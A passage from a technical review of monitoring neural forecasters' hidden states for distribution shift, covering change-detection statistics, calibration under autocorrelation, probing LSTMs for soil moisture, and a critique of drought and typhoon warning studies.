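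*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) bets on a classifier's guesses. The classifier receives one new sample and one held-back old sample, in random order, and guesses which is newer. Without a shift, any classifier is right half the time. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the threshold of 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses. The wealth grows in the long run only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time, much as CUSUM's sum climbs only if the shift exceeds k.

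A test of the recency method used camera images from a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The classifier learned from morning and afternoon images, then received evening images in order and retrained after each one. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.5 images on average, close to the minimum of 13. A conformal martingale on the raw images took 161 images on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. The same martingale on features from a pretrained network took 37 and missed the shift once. This is modest evidence for betting on internal vectors instead of raw inputs. In 300 trials without a shift, the recency method raised two false alarms, within its 1% limit.

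With this guarantee, detection becomes slower after a long period without a shift, because the gambler usually loses money while nothing changes. At these odds, the wealth after a year of daily bets without a shift is typically about 10^(−19). Even a perfect classifier would then need 128 correct guesses in a row to reach 100.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this loss. If Λ is a fair bet, the statistic R_t is the total wealth of a series of gamblers, one of whom joins each day with a stake of 1, so some of them always have fresh money when the shift begins. But the procedure guarantees only that the average run length before a false alarm (ARL0) is at least the threshold, and false alarms will eventually occur.

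Both betting methods assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely when nothing has changed. Hidden states break this assumption because today's state resembles yesterday's more than last year's, and because states vary with the season. In July, a classifier that compares each new river state with states held back from the whole year could often identify the newer one by its summer pattern, and 13 correct guesses would raise a false alarm within two weeks.

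Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by taking one image from each taxi run, because images from the same run are highly correlated. They leave correlated data to future work. A river has no separate runs, so an operator would have to space out the readings. In the linear unit with a rate of 0.9, states 30 days apart have a correlation of 0.04. If the operator took one reading a month and adjusted it for season, the assumption would nearly hold, but the earliest possible alarm would come after 13 months.

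### What autocorrelation does to a threshold

Autocorrelation also affects CUSUM. As a crude example, suppose the score takes a new, independent value every ten days and holds it until the next, so the average correlation between successive days is 0.9. With k = 1/2 and h = 5, any ten-day block with z above 1 adds more than 5 to the sum and triggers an alarm. That happens in at least 16% of blocks, so the ARL0 is at most about 63 days, compared with 930 for independent readings.

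A much higher threshold can restore the ARL0. In simulated rainfall, Foo and Chang needed h = 22.5 for an ARL0 of 500 days. If their scores had been independent and normal, a threshold of 4.4 would have been enough. By Siegmund's formula, 22.5 would then have given one false alarm about every 100 million years. Autocorrelation probably explains most of this difference. The higher threshold also delays detection. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum gains half a unit a day, so it takes about 45 days to reach 22.5 and only about nine to reach 4.4.

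Alternatively, the operator can predict each score from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors, which are closer to independent. However, this makes a lasting shift harder to detect. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the score becomes a shift of only 0.23 standard deviations in the prediction errors.

Kraevskiy and Prokhorov's detector shows how far overlapping windows can raise a threshold. A GRU summarises the past, and a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, converts each new observation into a latent vector. If nothing has changed, these vectors should follow a standard normal distribution. The score is the maximum mean discrepancy between a window of latent vectors and that distribution, and a Shiryaev–Roberts rule turns the scores into an alarm. Because the distribution of the vectors before any change is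 known in theory, they can find the threshold by simulation, without a calibration period.

Their theory requires windows that don't overlap, but in the experiments they moved the window one observation at a time, so most observations entered 20 or 25 successive scores. On three synthetic shifts they allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm over 175 windows, which corresponds to an ARL0 of about 3,400. If the scores had been independent and the likelihood ratio correct, a threshold of at most 3,400 would have been enough. The thresholds they set by simulation were between about e^24 and e^43. Because the simulation used the same overlap, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, at 1.8% to 2.9% over 1,000 trials for each shift.

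On images of handwritten digits, however, the false alarm rate was 16.5% to 18.7%. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov attribute this to insufficient training of the diffusion model, whose latent vectors had a variance of 0.845 instead of 1. The method also stops updating its summary of the past after an initial period and treats later observations as independent, but the weather on one day depends on the weather on previous days.

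### Estimating the threshold by block bootstrap

For an ordinary forecaster, the score's distribution in the absence of a shift can't be derived from theory, so the threshold h has to be set using the calibration period. Foo and Chang use a block bootstrap. They cut the calibration scores into 90-day blocks, join randomly chosen blocks into long artificial series, and run CUSUM on each series until it raises an alarm. They adjust h until the average time to an alarm matches the target ARL0.

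Drawing 90-day blocks preserves the autocorrelation, except at the joins. Drawing single days would destroy it and make the threshold far too low. Blocks cannot reproduce anything slower than 90 days, such as a wet year following a dry one, so the threshold may still be too low for a river whose flow stays correlated for longer than that.

### Seasonal baselines

A score with a yearly cycle can produce false alarms in one season and hide shifts in another. Foo and Chang subtract from the score a normal value for each day of the year, smoothed over 15 days on either side. Without this step, their CUSUM raised no alarm during a severe drought in Taiwan, because the seasonal swing in the defect was larger than the drought's effect.

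Subtracting a seasonal mean does not correct a seasonal change in spread. Suppose the score's standard deviation is 0.5 in the dry half of the year and 1.5 in the wet half. The overall standard deviation is then 1.12. A limit of three times that value produces about 2.3 false alarms a year, all in the wet season, although a normal score with constant spread would produce 0.5. Foo and Chang propose a separate mean and standard deviation for each calendar month:

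z_t = (d_t − μ(m)) / σ(m)

where m is the month. This needs only 24 stored numbers. They suggest it for the Horn of Africa, where the dry season disturbs the defect even in normal years, but they did not test it.

With monthly baselines, three years of data provide only about 90 days for each estimate of the mean. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is only as precise as one from seven independent readings, with a standard error of 0.38 standard deviations. If the baseline is too low by that amount, a CUSUM with k = 1/2 falls by an average of only 0.12 a day in normal times instead of 0.5, and false alarms become much more frequent in that month.

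### How much calibration data is enough

In Taiwan, Foo and Chang calibrated on data from 2017 to 2019. They judged a single year too short for a stable estimate of a one-year ARL0, and 2019 alone was unusually wet. Three years still contain only about twelve separate 90-day blocks. Generating thousands of artificial series reduces the simulation's random error but adds no new weather data.

In May, Foo and Chang had set stricter rules. They asked for at least five consecutive normal years, excluded any year with a declared drought or flood, and required a check on a separate year that the ARL0 is within 10% of its target. One year is too short to check this by counting false alarms. With an ARL0 of 500 days, we would expect 0.7 false alarms in a year, and a standard error of 10% would require about 100, or 137 years of data. Resampling the year in 90-day blocks gives an estimate that looks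 more precise, but the year contains only four such blocks. Pooling many stations would help, though less than their number suggests, because neighbouring stations share the same weather.

Excluding drought years keeps the event that the monitor should detect out of the baseline, but it also leaves a calibration period with less variable weather than usual. Moderately dry spells may therefore cause more false alarms than the stated ARL0 implies.

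A more basic problem is that the May paper's calibration years overlap with its training years. For example, Foo and Chang trained on satellite rainfall data from 1981 to 2015 and calibrated on 1981 to 2010. Training directly reduces the defect on the training years, so new data may produce a larger defect even without a shift, and a monitor that responds to a rise would then alarm too often. The July study of Taiwan avoids this by training on 2012 to 2016 and calibrating on later years.

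### After retraining

Retraining the forecaster invalidates the calibration, because the new network may represent the same weather with different hidden states. If an operator kept the old mean, spread and threshold, the retraining could look like a distribution shift. The operator has to run the new model over the calibration period, recompute the scores and seasonal baselines, repeat the bootstrap and restart the sum at zero. This takes little computing, but the calibration data must stay out of the new training set, and the most recent years would often improve the forecaster most.

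Recalibrating the monitor after every update is impractical when updates are frequent. In the test where Miao and colleagues updated their cloud-computing forecaster most often, a hidden-state monitor would have needed a new calibration about every seven steps.

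## When movement of the hidden state reflects a change in the environment

A well-calibrated alarm shows that the hidden state has moved, but not why. The cause may be a drought, a broken rain gauge or a software update. To attribute the movement to the environment, an operator needs evidence that the state follows real quantities such as soil moisture, and then has to rule out the other causes.

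### Soil moisture and snow inside river forecasters

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, compared the memory cells of two small LSTMs with the water stored in the landscape. They trained one ten-unit network for each of two American river basins to predict only the river's flow from a year of daily weather. Snow made up 56% of precipitation in one basin and none in the other. They had no measurements of the stored water, so they used an established hydrological model's estimates of snow, soil water and groundwater.

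Several cells in each network had correlations above 0.5 with these stores. The cell that best matched the snow rose with precipitation and fell with sunshine, and these inputs affected it only when temperatures were near or below freezing. A snowpack behaves the same way, and the network had been given no information about snow. But the matches were picked from 30 correlations, between ten cells and three stores, and in seasonal data some of these will be high even if no cell tracks a store. The groundwater match was also closer in the basin where groundwater supplied less of the flow, which makes little physical sense.

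In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) avoided doubts about the reference by taking both the flow and the stores from a 200-year simulation of a Minnesota watershed. An LSTM trained only on the simulated flow had hidden features that partly matched soil water and snowpack. The snow feature, for example, declined much more gradually than the snow did. Giving the LSTM separate estimates of soil water and snow as extra inputs cut its error on 80 unseen years from 0.72 to 0.50, which suggests that its hidden state had not fully captured them.

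A network may also spread one quantity over many cells. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, therefore used a probe, a simple model trained to read a known quantity out of all the internal values together. They trained one LSTM on the flow of 669 British catchments and then fitted a linear formula:

ŝ_t = β · c_t + b

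Here c_t is the cell state, a vector of 64 numbers, and ŝ_t is the estimated soil moisture. Lees and colleagues fitted β and b to ERA5-Land, a reanalysis that calculates soil moisture from past weather, and used the same values for every catchment.

The median correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.85 to 0.90 for the three soil layers in the top metre and 0.77 for the layer below. For snow depth it was 0.84 across 33 snowy catchments, so the probe explained about 71% of the variance, not the 84% the paper states. A snow probe fitted to all 669 catchments did not recover snow depth, because most of them get too little snow. Probing therefore requires knowing which variable to look for and roughly where to look.

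Kratzert and colleagues examined the cell state rather than h_t. An LSTM's output gate can keep a quantity stored in the cell state out of h_t until that quantity affects the forecast. A score computed only from h_t could therefore miss a growing snowpack until the snow melts.

*Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's state with readings from sensors in the ground. The model, LandWM, keeps a state for each 9 km square of the US Southern Great Plains and updates it every six hours from rain, other weather and satellite signals. Its training data included no soil moisture values. Physical formulas tie part of the state to the satellite signals, and that part had a median correlation of 0.82 with readings from 28 soil sensors.

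When Li and colleagues replaced the physical formulas with ordinary neural networks, the model forecast the satellite signals just as well, but the correlation fell to 0.32. A linear probe fitted to the sensor readings still recovered soil moisture from the full state, with a correlation of 0.81. An ordinary forecaster also lacks physical formulas, so its state may well encode soil moisture in a way that only a fitted probe can recover. Neither a Mahalanobis distance nor a backward defect is fitted to sensor readings, so neither can show whether soil moisture or something else has changed.

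### What a high correlation leaves open

ERA5-Land is a model driven by weather data, so a high correlation with it may only show that two models given similar weather agree. The probe of Lees and colleagues had a correlation of 0.64 with a satellite-based soil moisture product. ERA5-Land and the satellite product had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the probe's lower correlation with the satellite product is due to errors in the probe.

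The probe's result could also reflect season, because British soils are wet in winter and dry in summer, and almost anything with a yearly cycle will correlate with their moisture. As controls, Lees and colleagues refitted the probe using the cell state of a different catchment, and again using a cell state shifted by 180 days.

| Soil layer | Correct state | State of another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
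|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A 180-day shift inverts a yearly cycle, but a refitted probe can recover the cycle by reversing the sign of its weights. The last column is therefore a rough estimate of the correlation that a shared seasonal cycle would produce by itself, and the original correlations are well above it. The comparison between catchments is less reassuring, because in the 7–28 cm layer the state of another catchment accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 81% for the correct state. Much of the probe's performance therefore comes from weather that large parts of Britain share.

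Neither control tests whether the LSTM was needed. Li and colleagues fitted a regression on rainfall history directly to their soil sensor readings, and it reached 0.79, close to LandWM's 0.82. LandWM was more accurate when the satellite rainfall estimate missed a storm. In 26 to 28 of 36 such storms, depending on the training run, its change in soil moisture was closer to the sensors' than the regression's was. LandWM could do this because it also received satellite signals from the soil, which contradicted the rainfall estimate. A forecaster such as AIFL receives only weather and fixed attributes, so it has no second source to check the rainfall against.

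A state can also correlate well with a quantity and still respond wrongly to its cause. Li and colleagues built a version of LandWM with a GRU update, whose correlation with the soil sensors was 0.81, almost as high as the original's. They then added a storm of 20 to 50 mm to a single grid square. Natural storms of that size raised soil moisture at the sensors by 0.108 (as a fraction of soil volume), but in the GRU version it rose by only 0.002. When they applied the same storm to the whole region, it rose by 0.112, close to the natural response. Real storms cover many squares, so little in training required the network to respond to rain on just one. In the original LandWM, the rise was realistic for local rain (0.128) but too small for regional rain (0.035). A monitor of one square's state in the GRU version would therefore hardly respond to a purely local change, despite the high correlation.

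An accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee that the internal stores are right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built water-balance constraints into an LSTM and trained it on river flow from a snowy watershed in Colorado. The model simulated the flow accurately, and its cell states followed soil moisture over time, but it removed winter snow from the system instead of holding it until spring.

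A quantity that a probe can read may even play no part in the forecast. One way to check is to change the quantity inside the network. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes such an edit in GraphCast, a global weather model. Altering an internal feature for tropical cyclones changed the forecast in the way that physics would suggest. For a river LSTM with a linear probe, the smallest edit that raises the soil moisture reading by an amount a is

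c_t → c_t + a β / ||β||²

If the edited network then forecasts more runoff from the same rain, it is using something close to soil moisture. If the forecast doesn't change, the probe has probably found a by-product that the network doesn't use to forecast runoff. The edit should be small, because a large one may create a state that no real weather would produce.

Like alarm thresholds, probes don't carry over from one training run to the next. Reordering a hidden layer's units, along with their weights, leaves every forecast unchanged, and a layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orderings. Kratzert and colleagues found that cell 4 tracked snow, but in a retrained network any of the ten cells could do so, or several of them together.

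These correlations come from conditions like those in training, which is their most awkward limitation for a monitor. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physical tests for hydrological models, includes an LSTM flood forecaster that could be scored on 11 tests. The forecaster passed five, including one for settling under constant weather, and failed six, including every test that moved its inputs outside the training range. In one case, adding rain reduced the predicted runoff on later days by 0.18 mm a day. Distribution shift also moves inputs outside the training range, so the link between the hidden state and the soil may break down just when an operator relies on it.

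### What else moves the state

An alarm is weaker evidence of environmental change when its other causes are more common. Suppose that a site undergoes a lasting environmental change once in 20 years and a data fault once in five, and that the monitor detects 80% of each. With an ARL0 of 500 days, it also raises 0.73 false alarms a year by chance. We would then expect 0.04 alarms a year from environmental change and 0.16 from data faults, so only about 4% of all alarms would reflect a real change. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why an operator needs tests that separate the causes.

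| Cause | Typical trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or recalibrated sensor | Abrupt start at one site, through one channel | Replace the channel with its normal values, and compare neighbouring sites |
| Changed data pipeline or gap-filling | Many sites on the same day | Run the old and new pipelines on the same archived days |
| Ordinary season | Returns at the same time each year | Compare with the same season in the calibration period |
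| Rare but known weather | Large movement that fades after the event | Look for similar states in the historical record |
| State reset | Largest after a restart, then fading | Run a second copy with a longer warm-up |
| Retrained or compressed model | Every site at once, with ordinary inputs | Run the old and new models on the same archived data |

In LandWM, bad data moved the state. On 54 days, the satellite product showed at least 10 mm of rain at a station whose own gauge recorded no such storm. The median change in the soil sensors' readings was only −0.003, but LandWM's soil moisture rose by 0.030. The regression on rainfall history had no other satellite signals to correct it, and its soil moisture rose by 0.037.

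To trace a movement to one channel, the operator reruns the forecaster with that channel set to its seasonal normal and everything else unchanged. If S is the original score and S_(−j) is the score with channel j replaced, then S − S_(−j) measures how much channel j contributed. Foo and Chang's ablation of a typhoon channel is a related test. Because the network is nonlinear, the contributions need not add up to the total. Replacing a channel can also create impossible weather, such as average July sunshine during a week of heavy rain, which can itself produce an unusual hidden state. The main limitation is that the test identifies the channel but doesn't show whether the sensor is faulty or the environment has changed. A real drought and a blocked gauge both affect the state through the rainfall channel, so replacing that channel would remove the effect of either.

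Comparing neighbouring sites helps to distinguish a real change from an error in the data. Suppose the scores at two nearby sites each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45. A blocked gauge that raises one score by 1 shifts the difference by 2.2 standard deviations, while a regional drought that raises both by 1 leaves it unchanged. The comparison can mislead if a real change is local, such as a wildfire in one valley, or if neighbouring sites share a source of error, as all the squares in LandWM do through their satellite rainfall data.

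Changes to the data pipeline are harder to spot because they can resemble changes in the weather. For example, if a new version fills missing values with the long-term average and 30% of values are missing at random, the standard deviation of the state in the linear unit with a rate of 0.9 falls from 0.23 to 0.19. Foo and Chang's July monitor uses a sudden drop in the weather's variability as a sign of drought.

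Recalibrating a monitor after such a change can hide a problem without solving it. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector for sensor data from an industrial testbed. By 2017, a model built on data from 2015 was raising three or four false alarms an hour. Recalibration restored the intended false-alarm rate. However, the model's prediction errors still increased on data from December 2019, which the paper links to a change in the testbed's configuration.

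Seasons affect forecast errors as well as states. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, study what they call context-driven distribution shift. A context C, such as the time of year or a change in policy, alters the relation between past values X and future values Y:

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X, C)

A forecaster that ignores C learns an average over all contexts. Chen and colleagues trained one on illness data, and its errors averaged zero over the whole dataset but not in either of the two phases of the cycle they examined. They measure this effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the error distribution in each context from the distribution of all errors, averaged over contexts. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 in each season and average +0.5 in winter and −0.5 in summer, the result is about 0.11, compared with zero when there is no seasonal bias.

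Where this measure was high, briefly fine-tuning the forecaster on past data from similar contexts improved accuracy by an average of 8.7% to 15.1%, depending on the model. Where it was low, the improvement was 0.3% to 6.3%. Errors that rise every autumn may therefore come from a gap in the model rather than a new shift, so an operator should compare this autumn's errors with those of earlier autumns.

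For rare weather, the main clue is how long the effect lasts, which also depends on the season. Using a cut-off they chose by hand, Kratzert and colleagues estimated that the forecast in their snowy basin was influenced by less than the past 10 to 20 days in late summer, but by the past 140 to 150 days during the snowmelt. If the state is still displaced a month after an August storm, the storm is probably not the cause, whereas the same displacement in April could be due to heavy snow in December.

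Even small changes to a model can move its internal vectors without affecting its accuracy. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compares measures of this movement in slightly modified language models. In 124 cases where accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, a distance computed after rotating the two sets of vectors into the best alignment gave a false alarm 38.7% of the time, while another measure, called Shesha, gave one 6.5% of the time. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits moved its vectors by 0.74% on the Shesha measure, and storing them in 4 bits moved them by 3.6%. An operator who compresses a forecaster this way should therefore recalibrate its monitor.

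*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates model updates by adding random noise to the internal vectors, shifting them in one direction or rotating them. A pure rotation preserves every distance between states, so a nearest-neighbour monitor would work as before once the operator recomputed its reference states.

To check whether an alarm comes from a quirk of one network, the operator can train the forecaster from several random starting points, say five, and calibrate a monitor for each. If only one monitor raises an alarm, the cause is probably peculiar to that network. If all five do, the cause is probably in the data, though it may be a data fault rather than a change in the environment.

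### Harmful and harmless shifts

A real change in the environment may not harm the forecast. For example, a shift in an input that is pure noise should not make the model worse (*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, 2025).

Harmless shifts are common even in experiments designed to cause harm. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) removed most examples of certain groups from the training data of simple prediction models, then gradually brought those groups back. They generated 7,273 such shifts in four datasets. A sequential test on the true errors found an increase in the average error in only 17% of the shifts, and an increase in the share of large errors in 41%. A perfect detector of distribution shift would therefore have raised many alarms when there was no detectable increase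 in error.

Comparing signals can narrow down the type of shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that converts several monitoring signals, including drift in a model's internal vectors, into probabilities for covariate shift, concept shift and a shift in one subgroup. A rougher version needs only the inputs, the hidden state and the forecast error.

| Inputs | Hidden state | Forecast error | Likely explanation |
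|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Moved | Up | Harmful covariate shift, or faulty input data |
| Changed | Moved | Steady | Harmless shift that the forecaster handles |
| Changed | Steady | Steady | Change in something the forecast doesn't depend on |
| Changed | Steady | Up | The forecaster discards information that now matters |
| Steady | Moved | Steady or up | Changed model or reset, or an input change that the input monitor misses |
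| Steady | Steady | Up | Concept shift, or a fault in the measured outcomes |

The new dam belongs in the last row. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reproduces this kind of case in a classifier by gradually weakening the link between one input and the outcome over 20 steps. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but none of the standard label-free monitors raised a reliable alarm. A hidden-state monitor would not raise one reliably either. A faulty river gauge produces the same pattern as a dam, so the operator should check the gauge before concluding that the forecaster is at fault.

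The table's error column is also the last one an operator can fill in. In the retail system of Alam and colleagues, the error-based detector took 12 days to distinguish drift from normal variation, while statistical tests took six but raised more false alarms. Until the errors are known, an operator who sees the inputs and the state move cannot tell which of the table's first two rows applies.

Several methods try to fill that gap by estimating the errors. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error on each input. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones with few mistakes. In use, they track the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share has clearly increased, while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second model only has to rank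 errors roughly. In their tests on artificial shifts, it explained no more than about a quarter of the variance in the errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data with real differences between US states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

An operator could train such an error model on the hidden state instead of the raw inputs. The model would then use the state's memory to predict forecast error, which a plain distance does not do. However, the guarantee assumes that cases with a high predicted error but a low true error do not become more common after the shift, and the method would also fail to detect the dam.

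Disagreement between models can also substitute for the error. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a classifier whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs. They draw many sets of predictions from it and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. They raise an alarm if this rate exceeds nearly all the rates seen on normal data. Under certain assumptions about the shift, the method provably detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones.

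The equivalent for a forecaster would be to fit several readouts to the same hidden state and raise an alarm only when they disagree, however far the state has moved. The weakness is that the readouts can agree and be wrong, particularly if they share training data that contains nothing like the new conditions.

A few true outcomes can replace some of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that the assumptions behind purely label-free guarantees are hard to check. In its simplest form, their estimate of the current error is

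(average estimated error on all unlabelled cases) + (average of true minus estimated error on labelled cases)

The estimated errors come from comparing the forecaster's predictions with synthetic outcomes from another model. Suppose the estimated error averages 0.20 over all river gauges without recent records. At gauges with records, the estimated error is 0.21 but the true error is 0.26, so the estimate is 0.05 too low. Adding this difference to 0.20 gives a corrected estimate of 0.25 for the whole network. Because the correction uses real outcomes, it can reveal concept shift.

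The false alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the synthetic outcomes are, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. River gauges don't meet that condition because neighbouring rivers share the same weather. The gauges with continuous recent records are also unlikely to be a random sample of all gauges. A dam on a river without current records would change neither term of the estimate.

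### When state drift is evidence about the environment

Movement of the hidden state is good evidence of an environmental change under the following conditions:

- The model, data pipeline and reset schedule are the same as in the calibration period, or reruns on archived data show that changes to them are not responsible.
- The state is unusual for the time of year, and the movement lasts longer than the forecaster's memory of a single event.
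- Measurements from an independent source confirm the inputs that moved the state. Neighbouring sites count only if they don't share the same instrument or data product.
- The movement appears in several forecasters trained from different random starting points.

Claiming that a particular quantity has changed, for example that the soil is drier, requires more evidence. When checked against real measurements, a probe should recover that quantity from the hidden state more accurately than a regression on the raw inputs does. The probe's reading should also respond correctly when someone changes the rainfall, both at one site and across the region, and the current weather should not be too far outside the range in which the probe was tested. The operator needs at least some observed outcomes to claim that the change has made forecasts worse.

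Suppose that in the earlier illustration these checks eliminated 90% of the alarms from data faults and chance and kept 90% of those from real changes. The share of alarms that reflect a real change would rise from 4% to 29%, but more than half of the remaining alarms would still be due to chance. Also raising ARL0 from 500 to 5,000 days would increase the share that reflect a real change to about 61%, if the monitor could still detect the same changes.

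## Drought and flood warning from hidden states

Foo and Chang have twice applied the full method to rainfall, training a forecaster with the backward penalty and turning its backward defect into a calibrated alarm. In May 2026 they reported earlier drought warnings than a standard index gives, with about a third as many false alarms, and a four-hour lead in a flood. In July they used records from real weather stations and a different detector. The lead varied by region, they claimed no lead for flash floods, and the defect fell during droughts instead of rising.

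### The index used for comparison

Both studies compare the defect with SPI-3, the three-month version of the Standardized Precipitation Index. The European Commission's *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI-3)* describes the SPI as the most commonly used indicator of meteorological drought, a long period of below-average rain. To compute SPI-3, one totals a site's rain over the last three months, works out how unusual that total is in the long-term record, and converts the result to a standard normal scale. Zero is the median and negative values are dry. At −1, about 16% of comparable periods would be drier. ClimaHealth (2022) recommends at least 30 years of data.

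The index responds slowly by design because it totals three months of rain. If the rain stops today, the total a month from now will still include two months of normal rain. A score with a shorter memory can therefore respond to a drought sooner, but it is also noisier.

### Drought alarms in the May study

Foo and Chang trained forecasters on daily satellite rainfall for Taiwan and the Horn of Africa and on rain gauges in the Texas Hill Country. The networks also received temperature, humidity and vorticity, which measures how strongly the air is rotating. Foo and Chang defined the start of a drought as SPI-3 staying below −1 for two updates in a row. They compared a Shiryaev–Roberts rule on the defect with a CUSUM on SPI-3 and a simple threshold on the rainfall deficit, setting all three to an ARL0 of about 500 days. The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that were false.

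| Region | Detector | Droughts detected | False-alarm ratio | Mean lead over SPI-3, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Defect | 88% | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Taiwan | CUSUM on SPI-3 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Taiwan | Rainfall deficit | 73% | 0.27 | −3.2 |
| Horn of Africa | Defect | 84% | 0.09 | 11.8 |
| Horn of Africa | CUSUM on SPI-3 | 76% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Horn of Africa | Rainfall deficit | 69% | 0.31 | −5.1 |
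| Texas | Defect | 87% | 0.08 | 8.1 |
| Texas | CUSUM on SPI-3 | 78% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Texas | Rainfall deficit | 71% | 0.29 | −3.8 |

The defect performs best on every measure, but the false-alarm ratios are hard to reconcile with the matched ARL0. Detectors with the same ARL0 should raise about the same number of false alarms over the same drought-free days. The CUSUM's figures for Taiwan imply 0.20 false alarms per drought. If the defect had raised as many, its ratio would have been 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.88), or 0.19, rather than 0.07. Either the matching did not hold on the test data or the false alarms were not comparable.

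Another oddity in the table is that the false-alarm ratio equals the share of droughts missed for both comparison detectors in all three regions. The two are equal only when the number of false alarms equals the number of missed droughts, and there is no obvious reason for that to happen in all six cases.

Even taken at face value, the ratios would mislead an operator who runs the monitor all year. A ratio of 0.07 corresponds to 0.066 false alarms per drought, which is the number expected in 33 days of normal weather if the ARL0 is 500 days. Over five years without a drought, the same monitor would raise three or four false alarms.

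Foo and Chang also followed the 2020–2021 drought in the Zhuoshui basin of central Taiwan. The defect triggered an alarm on 12 July 2020, ten days before SPI-3 crossed −1 and 14 days before Taiwan's weather agency declared a drought. They attribute the early warning to weak vorticity and high temperatures, which rainfall indices like SPI-3 don't include.

They counted no false alarms from the defect between 2017 and 2019, compared with four from the CUSUM on SPI-3 and 11 from a rainfall threshold. An ARL0 of 500 days implies about 2.2 false alarms in three years, so there would be none by chance about 11% of the time. Eleven false alarms would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so the rainfall threshold was probably set more loosely than the defect's. The data used to calibrate the model also included those three years, which makes the absence of false alarms less impressive.

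### Typhoon Haikui

The flood case is Typhoon Haikui, which struck Taiwan in September 2023. Foo and Chang report that the defect raised an alarm for the Tamsui basin, in the north, at 21:30 UTC on 4 September. The official heavy-rain alert followed four hours later, and the rain peaked 6.5 hours after the alarm. A plain rainfall threshold was crossed at 00:10, 80 minutes before the official alert, although the results list it as 1.3 hours late. The defect's lead over this simplest alternative was therefore 2 hours 40 minutes.

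To find out what had driven the alarm, Foo and Chang replaced one input channel at a time with its long-run average and measured how much the peak in the defect shrank. Vorticity accounted for 54% of the excess, humidity for 31%, rainfall for 12% and temperature for 3%. This is the best illustration in either study of a hidden state combining several channels. But the rainfall threshold did not use vorticity or humidity. A simple monitor of those two channels might have gone off just as early, and they did not test one.

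Nobody could have obtained this lead at the time, because the vorticity came from a reanalysis, and Foo and Chang acknowledge that reanalysis data arrive four to five days late. They propose using a weather service's live analysis instead, which would first require correcting for differences between the two sources. The May definition of the defect also delays each score by an hour, because it pairs each state with the next one. In July they changed the definition to use only states already computed.

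The false-alarm count does not fit the stated calibration either. Foo and Chang set the ARL0 to 1,000 hours and report two false alarms from 2013 to 2022. Those ten years contain nearly 88,000 hours, so we would expect about 88 false alarms.

The storm's path is also in doubt. In the case study, Haikui comes ashore in Hualien County and moves north along the east coast. Ho (2023), in *Typhoon Haikui ends 1,471-day no-landfall streak in Taiwan*, reported a first landfall in Taitung County and a second in Kaohsiung, in the south-west, at 4 a.m. on 4 September, before the storm moved away to the west-northwest. The case study puts the heaviest rain in the north about 32 hours after that second landfall. Rain that late is possible, but the mismatch weakens the explanation that the network had detected an approaching rainband.

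### Warnings with and without the penalty

If the penalty makes the hidden state easier to monitor, removing it should make the warnings worse. Foo and Chang tested this on the Tamsui flood task by training with seven fixed values of the penalty weight λ. Without the penalty, the false-alarm ratio was 0.31, the same as for a plain rainfall threshold. It fell to 0.07 when λ was about 0.01. When λ was above 0.1, the forecasts became more than 2% worse.

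This is the most direct evidence in either study that the penalty helps with warnings. However, setting λ to zero also leaves the projector untrained. Fitting a projector to the unpenalised forecaster after training would show how much of the improvement comes from the projector alone.

In the July study, Foo and Chang compare forecasts with and without the penalty, but not warnings, so the study does not confirm the result. They describe a systematic sweep of warning performance over λ as future work and do not mention the earlier sweep. They also leave for later a comparison with a detector based on the errors of an ordinary LSTM. Nobody has yet shown, therefore, that the penalty improves warnings on real stations.

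### Weak forecasts and simulated weather

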